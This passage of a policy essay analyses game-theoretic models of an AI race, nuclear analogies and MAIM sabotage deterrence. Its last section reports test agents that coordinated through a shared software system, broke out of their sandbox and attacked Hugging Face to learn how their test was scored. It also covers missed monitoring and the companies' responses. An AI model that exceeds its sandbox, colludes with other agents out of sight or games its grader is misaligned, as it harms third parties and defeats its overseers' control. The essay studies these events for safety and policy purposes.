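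Tan therefore recommends combining inspections, an agreement to share the prize, and a penalty for deploying an unsafe system. Only the leader would pay the penalty, so it would not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 200 would raise the racing threshold to 51.25, the point at which deployment is worthwhile once the harm to both countries is counted. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller deposits would still help, especially against survivable disasters.

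By the same reasoning, Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both governments that D is larger than they had thought, but a larger D makes no difference if each is certain that the other will deploy. The prediction is much weaker if q is less than 1, because a frightening accident could then deter deployment directly and might also convince each government that the other had become more cautious. Governments' reactions to real incidents are better evidence on this point than the model.

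### The saviour premium

So far, both countries' systems have had the same chance of being safe. Tan also considers a country that thinks its own system would be safer. If it puts the chances at π_self for its own system and π_rival for the other, leading is better than following by

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance. If D is 100, the premium is 10, which is ten times the cost of deployment. The government would deploy even if AGI had no other value, to stop its rival from going first. A difference of one percentage point would be enough to cover the cost. If D were 1,000, a tenth of a percentage point would be enough, so a worse disaster encourages racing in this case.

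The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified moving fast in this way, according to Tan. Governments could reason similarly about each other's political systems. An American official might believe that a personalist leader would ignore his engineers, while a Chinese official might believe that American companies would cut corners to please investors. Both could believe that their own country is safer, though at most one would be right. If leaders overestimate their control over events, as Pauly and McDermott claim, such pairs of beliefs may be common.

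Research on which regimes are most careless might therefore make a race more dangerous even if its findings are correct, because evidence that a rival tolerates more accident risk gives the other side a reason to hurry. In the example, the government is right to prefer a 20% chance of disaster to a 30% chance if those are the only options, but there would be no risk from AGI if nobody deployed it.

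The premium therefore has less effect if the rival might wait. With an even chance that the rival deploys, the government in the example should deploy only if the prize is worth more than 7.5. The threshold was 13.75 without the premium, so distrust still lowers it, but not enough to justify deploying a worthless system.

The premium can also be negative. If a government thought its rival's system had a 90% chance of being safe, compared with 80% for its own, the racing threshold would be 13.75 even if the rival were certain to deploy. The rival's system could be safer if the rival were further behind and used the extra time for safety research. Tan assumes that such research makes AGI safer the longer it continues, but in the basic model the follower's system is as likely to cause a disaster as the leader's. The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy and its system is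 exactly as likely to cause a disaster.

### Models in which restraint can last

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between steady development and a faster approach that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared cost c. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that stays steady while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of coming first. A country's expected payoffs would be as follows.

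| This country's choice | c = 10, rival steady | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 30, rival steady | c = 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

If c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each if both had held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, each country does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if they can reach it. Mutual restraint becomes stable when c exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone, which is 20 in this example.

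But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 whether c is 10 or 30, because the disaster cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model. The two models therefore agree that a country does better to race if it is sure its rival will, and differ mainly on whether that certainty is justified. Tan argues that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, while Tan's model describes a race already under way. The distinction is reasonable, but countries racing to develop a system have not yet deployed it and may still believe that their rival can stop.

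Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries benefit from ordinary progress in the meantime. Suppose a country would gain a net 10 by accelerating alone if AGI arrived in the current round. For both countries to stay patient, steady progress must yield 10 more per round than rushing if the chance of AGI arriving that round is 50%, but only just over 1 more if the chance is 10%. Believing that AGI is close can therefore undermine restraint even if the prize and the disaster have not changed.

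*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that mutual restraint is clearly better than a race to build superintelligence, and that even the winner has reason to prefer it. The paper starts from two assumptions that people often use to justify racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. It argues that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous, because rivals might attack the project before it was finished, its makers might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and whoever did control the system could overthrow their own country's political institutions.

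They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races. Their example gives each country 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0, but their printed table swaps these numbers, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival did. With the numbers corrected, a country should cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least one in nine likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give a country enough confidence to cooperate.

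In another, less reassuring example of theirs, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. Because 10% is less than 20%, it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. How much a country must trust its rival before it will hold back therefore depends heavily on how bad it thinks defeat would be compared with catastrophe.

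*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, uses a simpler calculation. If a country's rival will wait, building superintelligence leads to either a win worth W or a disaster worth −D, while holding back is worth 0. Building is then worse than holding back if the probability of disaster is above W/(W + D). If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%, far below the 50% or more that some opponents of a treaty think would be necessary. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a country can lose only if its rival builds, but it does affect how sure the country must be that its rival will wait.

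### Four worlds and a 15% risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that a country might sensibly pause even if its rival kept racing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. In their model, each country either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a disaster on the same scale. C and the gap between the countries determine which of four "worlds" results.

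| World | What each country does | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Disaster would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause | Disaster would be fairly costly and the countries are close |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The gap is large and disaster would be moderately costly |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of losing outweighs fear of disaster |

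Their formulas give two thresholds for C, about 1.6 and 8.9, when the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and luck plays only a small part. Below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each country should pause even if the other races. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

Pausing alone can make sense in this model because the country that pauses still has a chance of winning with a safe system. When equally matched countries both race, the risk of disaster is 15%. If one pauses, it still wins about 18% of the time, which lowers the risk to about 12%. In Tan's model, by contrast, a country that waits cannot affect the risk, so the shared disaster drops out of its choice between racing and waiting.

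A large gap gives the two countries opposite incentives. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both took the same approach, and C is 3. The leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard should race, because taking risks is its best chance of catching up. An agreement that suited equally matched countries could therefore fail once one was clearly ahead.

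The way the model treats pausing limits what it can show about a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt, but in their formula somebody still builds superintelligence after both countries pause, with no risk of disaster. That makes a pause more attractive than a ban that left everyone without the technology. If a mutual pause were worth 0 instead, and a country that raced against a paused rival were sure to win, C would have to exceed about 5.7 rather than 1.6 for mutual restraint to last.

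Second, they present a variable in the model as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always succeeds. The variable instead measures how much winning depends on luck rather than speed. Doubling it in the first example lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. This result is plausible, but it isn't evidence that doubts about the technology would make countries pause.

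The 15% figure is also an assumption, supported by surveys. In one, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The surveys make 15% a reasonable figure to try, but they do not measure how much riskier a race would be than careful development. Lowering the figure to 5% raises the first threshold from 1.6 to 2.9, because racing is safer, but lowers the second from 8.9 to 5.2, because a country that takes less risk also gains less speed.

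### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about a country that holds back.

| Model | What happens if one country holds back | Does a worse disaster discourage racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival certainly deploys an equally unsafe system | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | The rival may also hold back | Yes, unless the rival is certain to accelerate |
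| Katzke and Futerman | The rival also prefers restraint if it trusts this country | Yes, if there is enough trust |
| Roussel and colleagues | This country may still win with a safe system | Yes, and a very costly disaster can justify pausing alone |

The result also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues make the shared cost, c, the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and list this as a limitation. Suppose instead that c is 30 if one accelerates and 60 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 10 by staying steady and 0 by accelerating too, so staying steady would be its best choice whatever its rival did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) allows danger to accumulate. Its simplest game between the United States and China leads to mutual sabotage. Adding new weapons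 or preemptive strikes makes the outcome worse, but cumulative risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

Whether more racers mean more danger depends partly on whether the first AGI could prevent any other from appearing. If it could, only the winner's safety would matter. If several systems could coexist, each might add a separate chance of disaster, and a developer that held back would remove one of those chances.

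Some models leave out the shared disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country wants to maximise its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, slowing down for safety always looks like a loss, and countries have no reason to fear a catastrophe. The conclusion that they will neglect safety follows almost directly from leaving the disaster out.

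In other games the risk is private, so a disaster harms only the player that causes it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and language models play an AI race in which a company's unsafe choices increase only its own risk. A company can therefore protect itself by playing safe, which it could not do if a disaster harmed everyone. In Tan's example, a disaster that hurt only the country that deployed would raise the racing threshold from 1.25 to 26.25. So caution in an experiment with private risk is weak evidence of how people would behave if the risk were shared.

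### What regime type could change

None of these models tests whether regime type matters. The players are countries or companies that may differ in capability or beliefs about safety, but not in who can remove the leader or whether advisers dare to report bad news. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a nation as a single rational actor leaves out its internal politics, and mention that the four-year US presidential cycle encourages short-term decisions.

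The threshold formula with q suggests that a leader's indifference to disaster matters more when the rival seems more likely to wait, and not at all when both leaders are certain that their rival will deploy. Suppose an insulated leader values the disaster at −10, while another values it at −100. If both are certain that their rival will deploy, both start racing when the prize is worth 1.25. If they see an even chance that the rival will deploy, the insulated leader starts at 2.5 and the other at 13.75. If they are certain that the rival will wait, the thresholds are 3.75 and 26.25.

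Regime type might also affect q. A personalist leader may find it easy to break a promise to wait, because nobody at home can punish him, and secrecy may make it harder for others to check whether he is keeping it. But he can also keep a policy in place for decades, while an elected government's successor might abandon it within a few years. Estimating these effects would require evidence about how well different governments keep agreements to limit dangerous technology, and none of the models includes any.

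## Where an AI race resembles a nuclear crisis and where it does not

The works that Hatz reviewed use nuclear history for three main purposes, none of which requires an AI race to be much like a nuclear crisis. Some borrow concepts. For example, researchers combined ideas about nuclear arms races and competition for patents, and found that investing in safety could increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty that locked in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason. A few cite the 1946 proposal to make equally ambitious ideas for AI, such as an international monopoly on computing power, seem less outlandish.

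Predicting how leaders will behave requires a closer match. Evidence about Khrushchev's or Mao's attitude to nuclear risk can help predict how a similar leader would handle AI only if AI and nuclear weapons present leaders with much the same choice. Hatz's review cannot show whether they do, because it included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and most of their authors presumably thought the comparison worthwhile from the start. Some of these authors also warn that there has been only one nuclear age, and that nobody can rerun it to learn which events mattered.

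| | Starting a war | Brinkmanship | Inadvertent escalation | AI racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the actor intend? | To gain something by force | To make a rival give way | To achieve a limited military aim | To build more capable AI before a rival does |
| Who suffers the disaster? | Mainly the countries at war, though the attacker expects to come out ahead | Both sides, and probably many other countries | Both sides, and probably many other countries | Possibly everyone, if developers lose control |
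| Does the actor use the danger as leverage? | Not usually | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Does backing down end the danger? | Usually, if the attacker backs down | Mostly | Only if leaders notice the danger in time | Not if rivals carry on |
| How visible is the danger? | Often visible as armies prepare | The rival has to see it | Often hidden until late | Partly hidden by secrecy and weak tests |
| How long does it last? | Days to years | Usually days or weeks | Hours to months | Years |
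| Who decides? | Heads of government | Heads of government, though officers may act alone | Leaders and military commanders | Companies as well as governments |
| Do rivals agree that the outcome would be a disaster? | Often not, because each may expect to win | Yes | Yes | No |

An AI race most resembles a nuclear crisis in that people may risk a shared disaster because losing seems worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect some officials to reason the same way about AI. Powell's formula for risk tolerance describes this choice well, whether the disaster is nuclear war or loss of control over AI.

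An AI race may last much longer than a nuclear crisis. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders into a deal within two weeks. In an AI race, the danger may build up through many decisions that each look minor. If a race carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every month, the risk over ten years would be about 11%, but no single month would feel as dangerous as October 1962. Leaders would have more time to negotiate, but they may never be frightened enough to do it.

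An AI race also has more people making the important decisions than a nuclear crisis does. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on, while private companies lead the development of AI. A president may not know how much risk a chief executive or an engineer is taking, so a study of heads of government alone could miss the people whose decisions matter most.

### A danger that nobody uses as a threat

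Brinkmanship works only if the opponent sees the danger and fears it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne imagines a military AI that can escalate a conflict on its own. An owner who switches it on and gives up the power to intervene makes a threat that leaves something to chance, because nobody knows how far the machine will go. This should make an enemy hesitate, unless the enemy has already switched on a similar machine. Machines don't feel fear as people do, so it is unclear when either machine would back down.

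The owner of Payne's machine wants the enemy to know about it, but a company training a new AI model usually wants people to think the model is safe, because otherwise customers might leave and regulators might step in. To practise brinkmanship, the company would have to announce that it was cancelling its safety tests and would restore them only if its rivals stopped work. The rivals would probably complain to the government or hurry to finish first. Some executives warn publicly about the dangers of AI, but a warning is brinkmanship only if the speaker is using the danger to win a concession.

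A leader known to be reckless may win concessions without a serious crisis. An AI developer that hides its recklessness gains no such leverage but still runs the risk, so differences in risk tolerance may affect the total danger more directly in an AI race than in a nuclear crisis.

The closest nuclear parallel may be the way governments handle their weapons from day to day. When the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near Thule, the risk of a crash was a side effect, not a way to frighten Moscow. The same is true of the risk a company creates when it shortens its tests to stay ahead of rivals. Evidence about how governments store warheads and report accidents may therefore be more useful than evidence about who won nuclear crises.

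### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Governments and companies have no such shared view of advanced AI. Several scholars in Hatz's review contrast this with the reaction to Hiroshima in 1945, when the bombing left little doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. A leader who thinks it is science fiction will not worry about losing control of it, however cautious she is about other dangers.

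Leaders in nuclear crises also disagreed about risk, as Kennedy and LeMay did over attacking Cuba. But they disagreed about how likely a nuclear war was, whereas people often disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is possible at all.

Even developers who take the danger seriously may disagree about which systems are safe. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines what happens to everyone. Suppose ten developers would each refuse to run a risk above 5%, and releasing a system carries a real risk of 20%. Each developer tests the system independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the risk is below 5%. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Although all ten have the same risk tolerance, any disaster would come from the developer whose tests were most misleading.

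Disbelief may also prevent some conflicts. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy have little reason to attack a rival for trying to build it. Convincing governments that AI is dangerous could therefore make them more alarmed by other countries' systems, as well as more careful with their own.

### The case for war initiation

If the purpose of racing is to dominate a rival, research on who starts wars may be a better guide than the history of brinkmanship. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe supporters of racing as expecting the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to take control over others. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that other states could consider a bid for such an advantage an act of war. A government that builds a system to overpower its neighbour is much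 like one that orders an invasion, since both expect to gain at the neighbour's expense.

The match is even closer if a government attacks a rival's AI programme, because bombing a data centre is an ordinary decision to use force. The leader would weigh the value of stopping the programme against the chance of failure and the harm from retaliation. A personalist leader might be more willing to order the attack, for the reasons Weeks gives for other uses of force.

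War-initiation research explains well why a government might enter a race, but not how carefully it would behave once it had. Suppose two governments both want to dominate their rivals, and one tests each new system for six months while the other tests for two weeks. The research would treat them alike, although the second is more likely to lose control of a system. Others may race without seeking dominance, such as a company that wants profits or a government that is trying to avoid being dominated.

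Winning the race might not bring dominance either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may require a very large lead, which would be hard to keep if rivals could steal the leading country's models or sabotage its data centres. They use illustrative payoffs to show how such doubts affect the choice of whether to race. In the version that favours racing, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. To account for the dangers of a race and the doubts about dominance, they lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 and for racing alone to 3.

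They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the rival does). But with these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance the rival will race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the further claims that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

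In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two powers can each retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

They argue that if one state alone had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that could defeat every other country, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger them all. Other states would fear this and want to stop the project, and at present they probably could. Advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies also have weak security. Rival states could start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Delaney's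 *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes energy infrastructure among the possible targets. A government that expects such attacks has less reason to start the project.

The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the most plausible path to dominance and a plausible way to lose control. They want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, set out a ladder of increasingly serious responses and allow inspections. Governments should also, in their view, avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that would alarm rivals.

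A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would act before its rival finished its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by whether it provides a secure second strike. But a secure second strike also gives leaders time to find out whether an alarm is false. A government that relies on sabotage may feel that it has to act before it is sure.

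*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a detailed case against the plan. MIRI agrees that states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but doubts that they would know when to act. AI is taking over research gradually, so a developer could approach full automation without any single step that clearly justified an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises a similar concern. Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the reasoning circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

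Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence does not require a precise red line. They point out that nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. The example is less reassuring than it looks because, with AI, a government might not know that its rival had crossed the line. If the grid failed, everyone would notice, and the main uncertainty would be how the United States would respond.

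MIRI also expects sabotage to delay projects rather than stop them. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress.

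If sabotage only reduces the chance of success, a government may decide to continue anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja cite an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that abandoning a programme leaves a government about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Suppose success is worth 100 points and sabotage has a 90% chance of preventing it. The remaining 10% chance is worth 10 points, so the government should continue unless failing would leave it more than about 11 points worse off than stopping. To do that much harm, rivals might have to attack other targets as well, which MIRI considers much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

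Leaders' tolerance for risk could matter a great deal. MIRI suggests that a cautious leadership might give up a project that would probably fail, even if the expected payoff favoured continuing. But it thinks fear or ambition could push leaders to accept risks they would normally avoid. It leaves differences between American and Chinese attitudes to risk for further research.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined rival. Threats could steer developers away from the riskiest methods and force them to spend money on security. If a government ignored repeated warnings and fortified its project, other states would at least have evidence that its intentions were hostile. That evidence could be misleading, though, because a government might fortify a data centre just to keep out spies.

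Better security could also leave rivals with fewer mild ways to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, states would have to enforce MAIM with missiles and might fire them at a data centre because of faulty intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create such dangers anyway, and that agreed procedures would reduce them. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not stop states from fearing one another. But a government that prepares to sabotage its rivals while leaving its own projects exposed may make an early attack easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether nuclear escalation would be more likely under MAIM or in an unrestrained race.

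MAIM would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms should eventually let developers manage without enormous data centres. MIRI would prefer to act earlier, by restricting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to monitor, though restricting them would also delay some of AI's benefits.

### Which parts of MAIM are brinkmanship

| Part of MAIM | Purpose | Is it brinkmanship? |
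|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage | To damage a project quietly | No, because the attacker is not using danger as leverage |
| Open cyberattacks after a warning | To show that the attacker will go further | Yes, if the attacker wants the rival to fear a wider conflict |
| Vague red lines | To leave a rival unsure what will provoke an attack | Only if the rival also fears that the conflict could get out of control |
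| Strikes on data centres | To destroy a project by force | No, but threatening them may be, if they could lead to a nuclear war neither side wants |
| Inspections | To check what a rival is doing | No, because they reduce the danger |

Where an AI race involves brinkmanship, a state's leverage comes from the danger of war, even if fear of losing control of AI is one reason it makes the threat. This partly avoids the problem that rivals disagree about how dangerous AI is, because they can still agree that a nuclear war would be a disaster. A leader who thinks superintelligence is harmless might slow down to avoid a war over it.

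MAIM also adds a risk of war. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrestrained race carried a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and that MAIM reduced this to 5% but created a separate 6% chance of nuclear war. The chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.94, or about 10.7%, slightly higher than without MAIM. Anyone who supports MAIM therefore has to judge whether it would prevent more danger than it created.

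The rival also has to expect the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if governments already believe that others find advanced AI alarming enough to attack a project building it. A leader who saw her country's project as ordinary research might ignore a warning or fail to recognise it. If the attack then surprised her and she took it for the start of a larger war, the result would be closer to inadvertent escalation than to brinkmanship.

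### How racing could lead to war

States could also fight over AI without adopting MAIM. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI, so two rivals may both expect to win a war. If one had secretly hacked the other's systems, the victim would enter a crisis with false confidence. Competition could also encourage armed forces to automate more decisions, leaving leaders less time to correct a mistake.

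Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could help locate nuclear submarines and warheads, and that even the impression that it can would push nuclear powers towards higher alert. Faster autonomous weapons could also threaten command systems, adding to the dangers of entanglement. Even if Fearon is right that well-prepared nuclear forces would survive, leaders who did not share his confidence might be quicker to fire in a crisis.

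The most direct result of a race would be a preventive war. States have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would do so now, since both have nuclear weapons and an attack might not destroy the other's AI programme. They think either would be more willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. But evidence of this would be harder to obtain than evidence of the missiles in the Cuban crisis, because a U-2 could photograph missile sites, while a photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

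Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks a crisis over Taiwan is much closer than most experts assume. He compares America's lead in AI with its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and argues that Xi Jinping may want to act before the United States can use its lead against China. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, without invading, and leave Washington to decide whether to resist. If China relied on the fear of war to make Washington accept the claim, the AI race would have led to brinkmanship in the original, nuclear sense.

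Ferguson's analogy also gives a reason for doubt, because the Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by building its own bomb rather than starting a war. Ferguson thinks the United States showed more restraint then than it does now. He also attributes a "paranoid psychology" to Marxist-Leninist leaders, but that is not much help in predicting what they will do, since Khrushchev both gambled over Cuba and quickly retreated. China may also have a reason to wait. Ferguson reports an estimate by Anthropic, an American AI company, that others would match its powerful Mythos model within six to 18 months.

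Ferguson wants the United States and China to agree on limits to AI, and argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He acknowledges that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly argue that the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once both were vulnerable. If AI follows that pattern, a large American lead would make an agreement harder to reach. But other research in Hatz's review finds that races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

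## How governments and companies have handled AI risk under competition

Events in 2026 roughly tested predictions from two of the formal models. Tan predicted that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. Roussel and colleagues predicted that restraint would become rational as governments came to fear loss of control more. The current versions of both papers date from May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company.

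Tan allows that a warning shot could frighten governments into changing the payoffs, for example by penalizing the developer of an unsafe system. Otherwise, Tan expects the race to continue, and even to speed up if each side thinks its own system is safer. To test this against an incident, we need to know who slowed down afterward, whether the incident was the reason, and whether anyone changed what developers stand to gain or lose.

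### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several unreleased and existing models could hack. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, and left off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

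Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used it this way, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Those 700 seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

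Many of the agents already had the right answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject it because they had obtained it in the wrong way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved these agents' results. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, and a few refused.

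Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, so it was an accident, but OpenAI had deliberately taken a risk by running tens of thousands of capable agents with weaker safeguards. It ran such tests to find out what safeguards its models needed. The Air Force's bomber near Thule was also a precaution that created a danger.

OpenAI also missed early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents soon had a new message board. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day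 before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The incident was a small warning shot. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the economic damage was minimal, whereas Tan's examples include a global market crash and a power cut to hospitals. If the race had carried on exactly as before, that would have only weakly supported Tan's argument, because people may ignore a minor accident for reasons unrelated to payoffs cancelling out.

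### What OpenAI did, and why

In response to the incident, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's safety policy had already committed it to pausing development at that level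 of ability. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It might therefore have paused even if the agents had stayed inside their test.

This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company also made a lasting change: it now monitors far more of its research, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company that expected to lose everything by falling slightly behind would be reluctant to accept that increase.

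But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the same period that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI's largest run was still on hold in late August, so the release does not prove that the pause was for show. But it suggests that the company was more willing to slow the next model than the one it was about to sell.

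### How rivals reacted

The incident led other companies to look for similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. Without OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders might never have learned of the breaches by Anthropic's models. Other developers may have had similar accidents that they haven't looked for or reported.

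On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reports. The part of the statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* is about the worry that companies may be close to automating AI research, not about the break-in, though the timing suggests a reaction to it. Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated global slowdown before the break-in, but at least one critic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubted that the company meant it.

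The incident's influence is clearest in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He says he came to favour a slower pace because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, and he urged every company to act as if the accident had been its own.

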